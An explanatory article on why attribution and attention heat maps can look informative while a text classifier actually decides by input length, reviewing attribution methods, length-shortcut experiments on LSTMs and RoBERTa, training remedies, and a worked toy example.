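# Why feature attribution and attention explanations can look informative while the model ignores the content

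## What do attribution and attention explanations claim to show?

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a few categories, such as spam or not spam. Modern classifiers are usually neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting many numerical parameters. Nobody can tell from those parameters why a network made a particular decision, so researchers have built methods to explain individual decisions after the fact. The most common methods give each word a score and colour the text accordingly, which produces a *heat map*. Two families of methods produce these maps. *Feature attribution* computes a score for how much each token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads text) contributed to one output. Attention explanations display *attention weights*, numbers that many networks already compute while producing an answer.

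*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives a typical example. A film reviewer wonders after fifteen minutes whether to leave the theatre or sleep, stays to the end, and finds it all "a waste of time". The classifier gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heat map highlights the word "waste". This does not establish that the classifier relied on the word, though Jain and Wallace call it tempting to conclude that "waste" caused the prediction. Readers are likely to accept that conclusion because most people would have underlined the same word themselves.

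### From tokens to a probability

The classifier behind that heat map first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, from a table learned in training. An encoder then produces a second vector for each token, called the hidden state. The encoder here is a BiLSTM, a network that processes the text once forwards and once backwards and carries information from token to token, so the hidden state for "waste" also reflects the words around it. Next the classifier combines all the hidden states into one vector for the whole text. It multiplies each number in that vector by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the *logit*, which can take any positive or negative value. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ then converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and the film review's 0.01 corresponds to a logit of about −4.6.

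Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also begin with a vector for each token and end with logits, but they have many layers of attention in between. Below, $f(x)$ is the model output being explained for a text $x$, either a logit or a probability.

### Seven ways to score a word

The most direct method is *leave-one-out*, or occlusion. Take token $t$ away, run the classifier again, and record the difference:

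$$f(x) - f(x_{-t})$$

A token's erasure score is the change in the model's output when that token is removed. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) uses a relative version of this score on three sentiment classifiers, averaged over the test sentences that contain a given word. "Waste" scored 4.6 in a bidirectional LSTM, 3.6 in a one-directional LSTM and 2.3 in a plain recurrent network. Some scores were negative, meaning that the classifier did better without the word, as with "revelatory" in a sentence that called a film flat apart from one revelatory performance. A token can be removed by *deletion*, which shortens the text, or by *masking*, which replaces it with a neutral symbol and keeps the number of tokens the same. These are very different operations for a classifier that responds to length.

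Gradient methods leave the text whole. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of an image classifier's score with respect to every pixel, and the same calculation works on the vector $x_t$ of a token:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_t}$$

The gradient measures how fast the output would change if the token's vector shifted very slightly. It has as many components as the vector, so a heat map shows its overall size. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one that the network is "looking at", which claims much more than the gradient establishes. Words are also discrete, so nobody can change "waste" very slightly, and the nearest other word's vector is some distance away. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, defend the gradient as the best available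 score for smooth classifiers on continuous data, and attribute its inconsistent results on text to this discreteness.

*Gradient times input* multiplies the derivative by the vector itself, component by component, and adds up:

$$x_t \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_t}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, explain the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate assumes that the slope at the actual input stays the same all the way to zero, so it is exact for a linear model but can be badly wrong for a nonlinear one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example in which the output equals $x$ until $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from then on. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient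 and its product with the input are both zero.

Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, collects the slope along the whole route from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual one:

$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change. A feature's score is therefore its share of the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. The shares always add up to that difference, a property called *completeness*. The scores depend heavily on the baseline, which *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes as an uninformative reference input with an output near zero. For images, a black picture can be the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend vectors of zeros but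 admit that no valid text corresponds to them.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to the inside of the classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make thousands of copies of a text with random words missing (15,000 in their sentiment experiments), run the classifier on each copy, and fit a simple linear model $g$ to the outputs:

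$$\arg\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

$z$ is a copy of the text with some words removed, and $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros showing which words remain. $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and $\Omega$ limits how many words the explanation may use. A word's score is its coefficient in $g$, which is roughly how much the word's presence changes the output among texts much like this one.

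*Shapley values* come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint profit among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought them into wide use under the name SHAP. If $F$ is the set of all tokens in the text and $f(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are known, token $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

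The formula averages how far the output moves when token $i$ is added, over every possible order of adding the tokens one at a time. Suppose a two-word text has a logit of 0 with neither word known, −3 with "waste" alone, 0 with "time" alone, and −4 with both. "Waste" moves the logit by −3 if it is added first and by −4 if it is added second, so its score is −3.5. "Time" gets −0.5. The starting point, here 0, is the *base value*, the output expected before any token is known. The base value plus the scores equals the model's output exactly. A text of 51 words has about two million billion subsets, so practical versions estimate the average from a sample or use other shortcuts.

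Attention weights are the odd ones out, because they are a working part of the classifier. They are the proportions in which it mixes the hidden states. The network computes a relevance score $s_t$ for each hidden state $h_t$ and turns the scores into shares that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad h = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

So the weight on "waste" is its hidden state's share of the mixture, which doesn't establish the word's share in the verdict. The hidden state also carries traces of the neighbouring words, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a token can influence the output of such a network through its memory as well as through attention. Li and colleagues had written that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", at least for tasks such as translation, where parts of the output line up with parts of the input.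 Jain and Wallace quote this without the qualification, present it as the common view, and argue against it. For the film review, they found a different set of weights that emphasised "was" and left the output at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, dispute that such substitutions prove Jain and Wallace's case.

These definitions can conflict even when applied correctly, so a word's contribution has no single meaning until someone picks a formula. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the actual case. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, since it alone sets the minimum. Shapley values split the credit equally, since the output stays at 0 until both inputs have risen. The researchers concede that a preference for either answer is "somewhat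 subjective".

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its output. A heat map can be either one without the other. In the paper's worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model actually reached its prediction.

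A reader who looks at the film review already knows why it is negative, and checks the heat map against that knowledge. A match shows that the heat map agrees with a human reading of the review, but it is easily mistaken for evidence about the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also cite work by Kaur and colleagues (2019) in which even experts trusted explanations too readily, so expertise does not seem to solve the problem. Wanting a justification may make matters worse. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as "a means to justify their clinical decision-making", and a plausible heat map will serve that purpose whatever the model did. Madsen, Chandar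 and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, warn of the same risk with language models, whose convincing but wrong explanations of their own answers create unsupported confidence.

Showing that people make better decisions with explanations also doesn't establish that the explanations reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust verdicts that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the particular words and marks were chosen at random.

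LIME's linear model should reproduce the classifier's outputs for similar texts, but a good match does not guarantee a faithful explanation. When two properties are correlated in the data, a simple model can match the classifier's outputs while using a different property. Potyka and colleagues give an example from credit scoring, in which a model has learned to give low scores to everyone in a certain ethnic group, most of whose members in the data have low incomes. A simple approximation that uses only income may match the model's outputs well, and it would make the biased model look unbiased.

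Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a testable claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, rather than dismissing heat maps altogether. They do not expect any method to be faithful everywhere, so they ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or kind of input. Heat maps also rest on the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their own method, which does not address the interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

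### Shortcuts, and a property with no place in the text

Explanations matter most when a classifier is right for the wrong reason. A *shortcut* is a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is meant to measure. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it scored 94% on held-out messages from the same collection. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", a part of the message header that appeared in 22% of the training messages. Of the messages containing that word, 99% were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, where the headers could not help, accuracy fell to 57.3%, not far above chance.

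Attribution worked well here, because the highlighted words exposed a fault that the accuracy figure had hidden. Such evidence can also change whether people trust a model. When the same researchers deliberately trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it before they saw explanations and 3 of 27 afterwards. But the word "Posting" and the patch of snow each have a location in the input that can be highlighted. Highlighting fails for a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a case Ribeiro and colleagues mention briefly. The presence or absence of individual patches cannot explain that label, because the tint belongs to the whole picture.

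A heat map of word scores cannot show that a classifier relied on a text's length, because length is a property of the whole text. All seven methods give one score per token, whether the scores are shares of an output, slopes, coefficients or proportions in a mixture. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, Shapley values and several related methods even have the same form, a base value plus one term for each feature present, and on a heat map those features are the words. The film review has 51 words, so it gets 51 scores and none for its length. Suppose the classifier had learned that long reviews are negative and had marked this one down for its length alone. "Waste" would then have contributed no more than "the" or "movie", and the correct explanation would be the word count. The heat map would still score only the words, so the reader would look for the reason among them.

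## Can a text classifier decide by length alone?

A classifier can decide by length alone, and one trained on insurance claims came close to doing so. *Preventing RNN from Using Sequence Length as a Feature* (Baillargeon, Cossette and Lamontagne, 2022) describes a recurrent neural network, which reads a text in order and updates a memory as it goes, trained to sort claims into benign and catastrophic. Each claim was a series of notes, averaging 300 for catastrophic claims and 50 for benign ones. When the researchers tried to extract the risk factors behind the catastrophic claims, they discovered that the network was relying mainly on the length of the input. They had noticed the difference in length when they first explored the data, but they knew of no published warning that a network might exploit it.

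Baillargeon and colleagues concede that length may be a legitimate feature, since the model stays accurate on new claims whose lengths follow the same pattern, but they object that any change in how much people write would invalidate its classifications. Timing may be a bigger problem. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, explain that the work was meant to warn analysts early about costly claims. A costly claim probably produces a long file because the case stays open and more people write notes about it. Length would then be a consequence of the outcome, and every file would still be short when a warning would be useful. Neither paper reports at what stage of a claim the researchers counted the notes, so it's unclear how far this problem applies to their data.

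Length can also be a fair clue. In *Actuarial Applications of Natural Language Processing Using Transformers*, Troxler and Schelldorfer (2023) study 6,949 reports of American road accidents, from 60 to 1,248 words long, and find that a report's length correlates with the number of vehicles involved. Each additional car and driver takes more sentences to describe. A model that guessed the number of vehicles from the length would be using real information, available as soon as the report was finished. Whether a model should use length is a separate question from whether a heat map can faithfully explain its decisions.

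Baillargeon and colleagues call length-reliant models "trivially explainable regardless of text content", and both papers warn that such models defeat explanation methods. Neither paper applies an explanation method to the length-reliant models it trains, so the warning is an inference. The experiments do show how readily networks learn to use length.

### How a network measures length

Nobody gives the network a word count, so it has to compute one. The recurrent network in these experiments is an LSTM, whose memory consists of cells that it updates at every token:

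$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the content of one cell after token $t$, $f_t$ is the fraction of the old content that the network keeps, and $i_t g_t$ is what it adds. Suppose training pushes $f_t$ to 1 and $i_t g_t$ to the same small constant $k$ for every token. After $n$ tokens the cell then contains $kn$, whatever the tokens were. With $k = 0.01$, a sequence of 50 steps gives 0.5 and one of 300 steps gives 3. The LSTM applies tanh to these values before passing them on, which gives about 0.46 and 0.995, and the final layer needs only a threshold between them.

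LSTMs can learn to measure length from examples. In *Machine Learning on Sequential Data Using a Recurrent Weighted Average*, Ostmeyer and Cowell (2017) filled sequences of up to 1,000 steps with random numbers and labelled each sequence by whether it was longer than 500 steps. An LSTM learned to classify them almost perfectly, but needed more than 2,000 training steps of 100 sequences each. The paper's own network, which keeps a running weighted average of its inputs, needed fewer than 100 training steps. The random numbers averaged zero, so their sum would have revealed little about length.

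A transformer reads all tokens at once and has no running counter, but its attention weights already depend on length because they must sum to 1. If an attention head (one of several attention calculations that run side by side) gives every token the same relevance score, each of the $n$ tokens gets the weight $1/n$. Many transformers place a special marker at the start of every text. Suppose the head represents that marker by the value 1 and every other token by 0. Its output is then

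$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_t v_t = \frac{1}{n}\cdot 1 + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot 0 = \frac{1}{n}$$

which is 0.02 for a text of 50 tokens and 0.002 for one of 500. Later layers can amplify the difference. This proves that a single head is enough to measure length, but it isn't evidence that trained transformers do it this way.

Many classifiers represent a text by the average of its token vectors, and the size of this average can also carry information about the text's length. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that it tends to shrink as texts grow longer. The more vectors are averaged, the more their individual differences cancel out.

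### Sorting random noise

Baillargeon and colleagues tested how large a difference in length a network needs to tell two classes apart. They removed the content by making every "token" a list of 300 random numbers between 0 and 1. The two classes differed only in length, which the researchers drew from two bell curves. They trained an LSTM on 10,000 sequences and tested it on another 10,000. A network that ignored length would get half of them right.

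The accuracy a classifier can reach from length alone depends on how much the two classes' bell curves overlap. Where they overlap, a classifier that uses only length can do no better than guess, so if the classes are equally common, its best possible accuracy is 1 minus half the overlap. Baillargeon and colleagues don't calculate this limit, but it makes their figures easier to judge.

| Average length, first class (standard deviation) | Average length, second class (standard deviation) | Overlap | LSTM accuracy | Ceiling for length alone |
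|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (2) | 10 (2) | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 (2) | 11 (2) | 80% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 10 (2) | 13 (3) | 50% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 10 (2) | 20 (4) | 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 (2) | 100 (10) | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With an overlap of 50% or less, the LSTM gained nearly all of the advantage available from length. At 80% it gained almost none, so Baillargeon and colleagues suggest treating an overlap below 80% as a warning sign. That threshold comes from a small training set of pure noise, and it was too generous for a larger network trained on real reviews.

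### The reversed-length test

Real texts also have content that a network could use, so the next question is whether it uses content or length. Baillargeon and colleagues started with 3.6 million Amazon reviews, half positive and half negative. The two classes had similar lengths, with a median of 79 tokens for positive reviews and 90 for negative ones. They created a gap by removing all positive reviews longer than 79 tokens and all negative reviews shorter than 90. The remaining reviews were still ordinary customer writing, but their length now predicted the label as reliably as their words did.

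They then tested the network on the original test reviews and on three altered sets. The first had the same length gap as the training data. The second, the reversed-length test, contained the reviews that this selection had left out, so the positive ones were long and the negative ones short. A network that uses the content should do about equally well on these two sets, while one that relies on length should be right on the first and wrong on the second.

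A low score on the reversed set could have another cause, however. Long positive reviews may be written differently from short ones, and the network's training data contained no long positive reviews. For the third set, the researchers therefore changed the lengths of the reversed reviews back by cutting the long positive ones short and adding a copy of each short negative one to its end. Neither change adds new information about the product.

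| Training reviews | Original test | Same gap | Reversed | Reversed, lengths changed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.7% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 92.8% |
| With length gap | 53.2% | 100.0% | 7.0% | 90.4% |

The network trained with the gap got 7.0% of the reversed reviews right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When the lengths changed, its accuracy on the same reviews rose to 90.4%, so unfamiliar content can't have been the main problem. The 7.0% may not reflect any use of the content, because the reversed set contains both positive and negative reviews of 80 to 89 tokens, a range missing from the training data, and a pure length rule would get some of these right wherever its cut-off fell. The 53.2% on the original test isn't evidence that the network partly used the content either, because that test set is roughly an even mixture of the other two, and the average of 100.0%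 and 7.0% is 53.5%.

The perfect score is the most worrying figure in practice because developers usually test on held-out portions of their own data, which have the same length gap as the rest. On such a test, the network that ignores the content scores higher (100.0%) than the one that uses it (94.7%). Baillargeon and colleagues point out that this also makes comparisons between different kinds of classifier unfair.

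### The same test on transformers

LSTMs were already old technology in 2022, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne repeated the test with RoBERTa, a transformer that had learned from large amounts of text before they adapted it to each task. The four datasets were Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews, MNLI and QNLI. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence answers a question. For each dataset, the researchers chose cut-off lengths and kept only the training examples that fell in the length range assigned to their label. For Yelp, for instance, they kept negative reviews above 127 tokens and positive ones below.

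| Dataset | Full test | Same gap | Reversed | Reversed, after training on unaltered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 94.1% |
| Yelp | 56.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| MNLI | 34.1% | 100.0% | 13.3% | 83.3% |
| QNLI | 46.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 91.6% |

On three of the datasets, RoBERTa classified none of the reversed examples correctly, although the same network gets more than 90% of them right after ordinary training. Its knowledge of language did not prevent this failure. On MNLI it scored 13.3%, well below the 33% expected from random guessing, and that figure may be too high. The cut-offs divide the MNLI examples by length into thirds, so about a third of the test pairs should fall into the same-gap set. If the model got all of those right and 34.1% right overall, it can have classified only about 1% of the reversed pairs correctly.

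All these figures come from single training runs. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain a drop from 97% to 0%, but it could explain differences of a few points. The row for RoBERTa trained on unaltered Amazon reviews also looks like a copy, because its three scores are exactly the same as the LSTM's in the earlier paper, which is improbable for two such different networks. The collapse on the reversed reviews doesn't depend on that row.

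Classes rarely separate completely by length outside the laboratory, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne also trained RoBERTa on reviews whose lengths partly overlapped. At 80% overlap it got 77% of the reversed Amazon reviews right, against 94% after ordinary training. At 50% overlap it got 38%, worse than guessing, and at 25% it got 15%. On Yelp the figures were 89%, 43% and 19%. As the overlap fell from 80% to 25%, accuracy on Amazon reviews with the same length gap as in training rose from 95% to 99%. Developers would normally test on reviews like these, so they would see the model improve as it relied less on the content.

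A larger version of RoBERTa, Electra (pretrained on a different task from RoBERTa) and BigBird (built for long documents) behaved the same way. All three scored 100% on Yelp reviews with the length gap they were trained on and close to zero when the gap was reversed.

The researchers also looked for the part of RoBERTa that learns length by training one part at a time and freezing the rest. Training only the encoder, the twelve layers that contain the attention heads, produced the full effect, with 100% accuracy when the test set had the same length gap as the training set and 0% when the gap was reversed. Training only the final classification layer gave 98% and 51%. That layer can't count tokens, so the encoder's output must have carried information about length before fine-tuning. Training only the embedding layer, which turns tokens and their positions into vectors, left accuracy at about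 55% on every test set. This surprised the researchers, because position vectors seem an obvious place for information about length. But a model that scores 55% everywhere has barely learned the task, so this result can't rule out that position vectors contribute when all the parts learn together.

### Gaps that nobody built

In all these experiments, the researchers created the length gap themselves. Baillargeon and Lamontagne state that most public datasets don't have this problem and suspect it occurs mainly in private collections, such as medical and insurance files. Outsiders can't inspect those, so nobody knows how common the problem is there.

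Some public collections already have a length gap between real and fake articles. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, examined a collection of Urdu news in which fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35, because the real ones are mostly brief agency dispatches. A multilingual version of RoBERTa trained on this collection reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances two kinds of error) of 0.929 on articles from the same source. On a second collection, half fake and half real, with articles of about 165 words in both classes, it labelled 99.7% as fake, as would be expected if it had learned to treat long articles as fake.

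But a model with a different fault might do the same. Haroon capped all articles at 50 words and retrained, and the F1 score fell by only 0.007. He takes this to mean that length had inflated the score only slightly. But many fake articles would now have exactly 50 words while most real ones would have fewer, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model relied on length. His English results give a better reason not to assume that length caused the collapse into one class. A model trained on one collection of English news also put nearly every article from another collection into a single class, although it received only the first 256 tokens of articles that averaged more than 1,100, which hid most of the difference in length. Another weakness of the preprint is that it reports a macro F1 score of 0.005 for the Urdu transfer, where a model that labelled everything fake would get about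 0.33.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne report that Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, found that XLNet, another transformer, used an essay's length to grade it. Length is probably relevant to the grade, since a student with more to say will often write more. But a student can also pad an essay with empty sentences, and a grader that relies on length would reward the padding. Jeon and Strube's remedy assumes that the distribution of words in an essay predicts its score. Baillargeon and Lamontagne judged that this assumption would not carry over to text classification.

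Much larger language models can also pick up a length bias from examples in the prompt, without further training. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) reports that models' answers showed this bias when the labelled examples in the prompt were long for one label and short for the other. The bias persisted when the difference in average length between the labels was smaller. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3, a model with eight billion parameters, into a length-biased classifier and tested whether prompt examples with the opposite lengths would counteract the bias. These experiments are closer to how people now use language models as classifiers than experiments with RoBERTa are.

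### Remedies in training

Baillargeon and colleagues first tried regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting accidental patterns. They used dropout, which sets a random share of the inputs to zero during training, but the LSTM still sorted random noise perfectly at rates of 25%, 50% and 75%. Zeroing an input doesn't change the number of steps, so a network that counts steps would be unaffected. Giving the LSTM a smaller memory didn't help either.

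Weight decay, which penalises large parameter values and so pushes the network towards simpler solutions, worked better. At a setting of 0.1, accuracy on random noise fell to 0.50, as it should. The researchers also planted an obvious clue, a vector of ones, in what they describe as 10% of the positive sequences, and accuracy on that data stayed at 1.00. They conclude that the network had switched from length to the clue. However, if only one positive sequence in ten contained the clue, it alone could raise accuracy no higher than 0.55, so either the description is imprecise or the network was still using length.

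On the Amazon reviews, weight decay reduced the network's reliance on length but did not eliminate it. With the best setting the researchers found, accuracy rose from 7.0% to 63.9% on the reversed reviews and from 53.2% to 76.6% on the original test set. The network still scored 89.6% on reviews with the familiar length gap, almost 26 points more than on the reversed ones. Baillargeon and Lamontagne report that weight decay also failed to eliminate the use of length in the insurance project that had started the work.

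They therefore tried two ways of changing the data instead of the network. The first drops every training text whose length falls outside the range that both classes share. The second, augmentation, makes short texts longer and long texts shorter. To lengthen a text, they inserted blanks at random places and had RoBERTa fill them in. To shorten one, they replaced pairs of neighbouring words with a single blank per pair, which RoBERTa then filled. Accuracy on the full, unaltered test sets changed as follows.

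| Dataset and overlap | No remedy | Texts outside the overlap dropped | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 80% | 87.7% | 95.4% | 90.4% |
| Amazon, 50% | 70.3% | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Amazon, 25% | 60.0% | 94.7% | 69.2% |
| Amazon, 0% | 53.2% | not possible | 62.8% |
| Yelp, 80% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 86.6% |
| Yelp, 50% | 74.6% | 97.8% | 73.9% |
| Yelp, 25% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 79.1% |
| Yelp, 0% | 56.0% | not possible | 69.0% |

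Dropping texts restored normal accuracy wherever it was possible. In the Amazon case with 25% overlap, the model learned only from reviews of 70 to 85 tokens and still classified 94.7% of reviews of all lengths correctly. This is good evidence that RoBERTa can classify reviews by their content when it can't rely on length. But these collections contain hundreds of thousands or millions of reviews, and an insurer with a few thousand claims can't discard most of them. The remaining claims might also be unusual, since a catastrophic claim with as few notes as a benign one is presumably not typical.

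Augmentation works without any overlap, but it recovered much less, and it made the Yelp model worse at 80% overlap. Baillargeon and Lamontagne write that it helped both datasets at 50% overlap and below, but their figures for Yelp at 50% show a slight fall, from 74.6% to 73.9%, which in a single run could be chance.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested a remedy that changes what the network is rewarded for. *Invariant risk minimisation* requires training data in at least two groups, or environments, in which the shortcut predicts the label to different degrees. The training minimises

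$$\sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the classifier's logit, $R^e$ is its average error in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large if multiplying all logits by a number $w$ slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in one of the environments. Take a rule based on length that is right 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The ideal logit for a 90% chance is about 2.2 and for a 70% chance about 0.85, so no single level of confidence suits both environments and the rule incurs a penalty. A clue in the words that is equally reliable in both escapes it.

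One experiment used these same percentages in a task where the model had to tell plots of romance films from plots of thrillers. In training, most romances were long and most thrillers short, while in the test all romances were short and all thrillers long. Averaged over three runs, ordinary training scored 20.9% on the reversed test and invariant risk minimisation scored 70.1%. However, invariant risk minimisation lowered the score from 79.4% to 71.6% on plots whose lengths followed the training pattern. In a second task, sorting news articles into four topics, ordinary training still scored 75.6% on articles with misleading lengths, and invariant risk minimisation raised this to 83.6%. Topic words are probably easier to use than the subtler signs of a romance, so a length gap does less damage when the content is easy to classify.

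Grunenwald and colleagues used small models. They left DistilBERT, a compact transformer, unchanged and trained only a final layer on top of it, and they caution that a fully trained network could behave differently. The method also needs environments in which the link between length and label varies. An insurer could try it by comparing branches with different note-taking habits, but if costly claims produce equally long files in every branch, the penalty has no variation to detect.

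## What does a heat map show when only length decides?

Baillargeon and colleagues never ran an explanation method on their length-reliant networks, but a classifier small enough to calculate by hand can stand in for them. The following one is an invention for illustration, not a trained network. For a text of $n$ words, each of them one token, its logit is

$$f(x) = 0.1\,(n - 50) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} c_t$$

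where $c_t$ is +0.001 for half the words and −0.001 for the other half. In a text of 80 words the content terms cancel, so the logit is 3.0 and the probability 0.953. Even if all 80 words leaned the same way, the probability would stay between 0.949 and 0.956. To change the verdict, someone would have to cut the text to fewer than 50 words. The correct explanation of the output is therefore that the text has 80 words.

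### Deletion and masking

Deleting a word from this text lowers the logit by 0.1 because the text gets shorter, and also removes the word's own contribution of +0.001 or −0.001. The leave-one-out score is therefore 0.101 for half the words and 0.099 for the others. The Shapley values are the same, since adding a word changes the logit by the same amount regardless of which words are already present. Masking a word keeps the length at 80, so if the neutral symbol has no content of its own, each word's score is just its own contribution of +0.001 or −0.001.

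| How words are removed | Base value | Score of each word | Sum of scores | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | −5.0 | 0.101 or 0.099 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Masking | 3.0 | +0.001 or −0.001 | 0 | 3.0 |

The base value is the model's output for an empty text under deletion, and for a row of 80 masks under masking. Both rows of the table are correct Shapley values for the same text and model, although the scores differ by a factor of about a hundred and half of them differ in sign. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show that there are many ways to set up the calculation for a given model, with very different results. They conclude that this makes the uniqueness proof meaningless. That proof, which people often use to justify Shapley values, shows that only one method satisfies certain reasonable axioms.

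A text of 20 words has a logit of −3.0 and a probability of 0.047, so it gets the opposite verdict from the long text. Yet its words get the same scores as those in the long text, 0.101 and 0.099 under deletion and ±0.001 under masking. The two texts differ only in the number of scores to add up under deletion and only in the base value under masking. Comparing the two heat maps word by word would therefore not show why the model accepted one text and rejected the other.

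### How colours magnify small differences

The scale used to convert scores into colours can matter more than the scores themselves. The text plot in SHAP, a software package named after Lundberg and Lee's method, scales its colours by the largest absolute score in the text. When the scores come from masking, every word in the invented example therefore gets full-strength colour, half in the positive colour and half in the negative. Yet masking one of the positive words would change the probability only from 0.95257 to 0.95253.

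Under deletion, the same scale gives an almost uniform block of colour, because 0.099 is 98% of 0.101. A scale that runs from the lowest score to the highest would leave half the words blank and give the other half the strongest colour, turning a 2% difference into maximum contrast. Both conventions are in use. Treescope's *text_on_color* function, which prints text on a coloured background, uses a scale symmetric around zero unless the user sets a minimum. Shapiq, another explanation package, lets the user fix a maximum score so that colours are comparable across sentences, but doesn't set one by default.

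The heat map can also look sensible. A network that relies on length may still have learned a little about the words, so their tiny positive and negative scores might match the sentiment of the text. "Superb" would then appear in one colour and "waste" in the other, as a reader would expect, even though neither word noticeably affected the output.

### Why length gives every word the same score

The equal scores don't depend on the particular numbers in the example. Let $F$ be the set of the $n$ words in a text, and suppose that the output with only the words in $S$ present depends on how many there are and on nothing else, so that $f(S) = g(|S|)$. *The Explanation Game* (2019) lists the axioms that Shapley values satisfy. One is symmetry: two players who always make the same contribution receive equal credit. For any two words $i$ and $j$, and any set $S$ that contains neither of them,

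$$f(S \cup \{i\}) = g(|S|+1) = f(S \cup \{j\})$$

The two words always make the same contribution, so their scores are equal. This is true of every pair, so all $n$ scores are equal. By a second axiom, efficiency, they add up to the output minus the base value, so each word receives

$$\phi_i = \frac{g(n) - g(0)}{n}$$

whatever the shape of $g$. If the model also responds slightly to content, the output is $g(|S|) + h(S)$, where $h$ is the content part. By a third axiom, linearity, each word's score is then its equal share of the length effect plus its Shapley value for $h$. All the differences between words come from $h$, however little $h$ contributes to the output. Since a heat map makes differences visible, it displays the part of the model that did not decide.

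Masking keeps the number of tokens at $n$ whichever words are hidden, so each word's share of the length effect is zero and the whole effect goes into the base value. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out that the base value belongs to no feature and relates it to class balance, or how common each class is. That reading makes sense when the base value is an average over many examples, and so is the same for every input. But SHAP's tool for masking text makes a single masked version of each text and doesn't average over samples, so the base value changes from text to text. In the invented model, it is 3.0 for an 80-word text and −3.0 for a 20-word text. A reader who took it for a constant that reflects class balance would overlook the only number that shows the effect of length.

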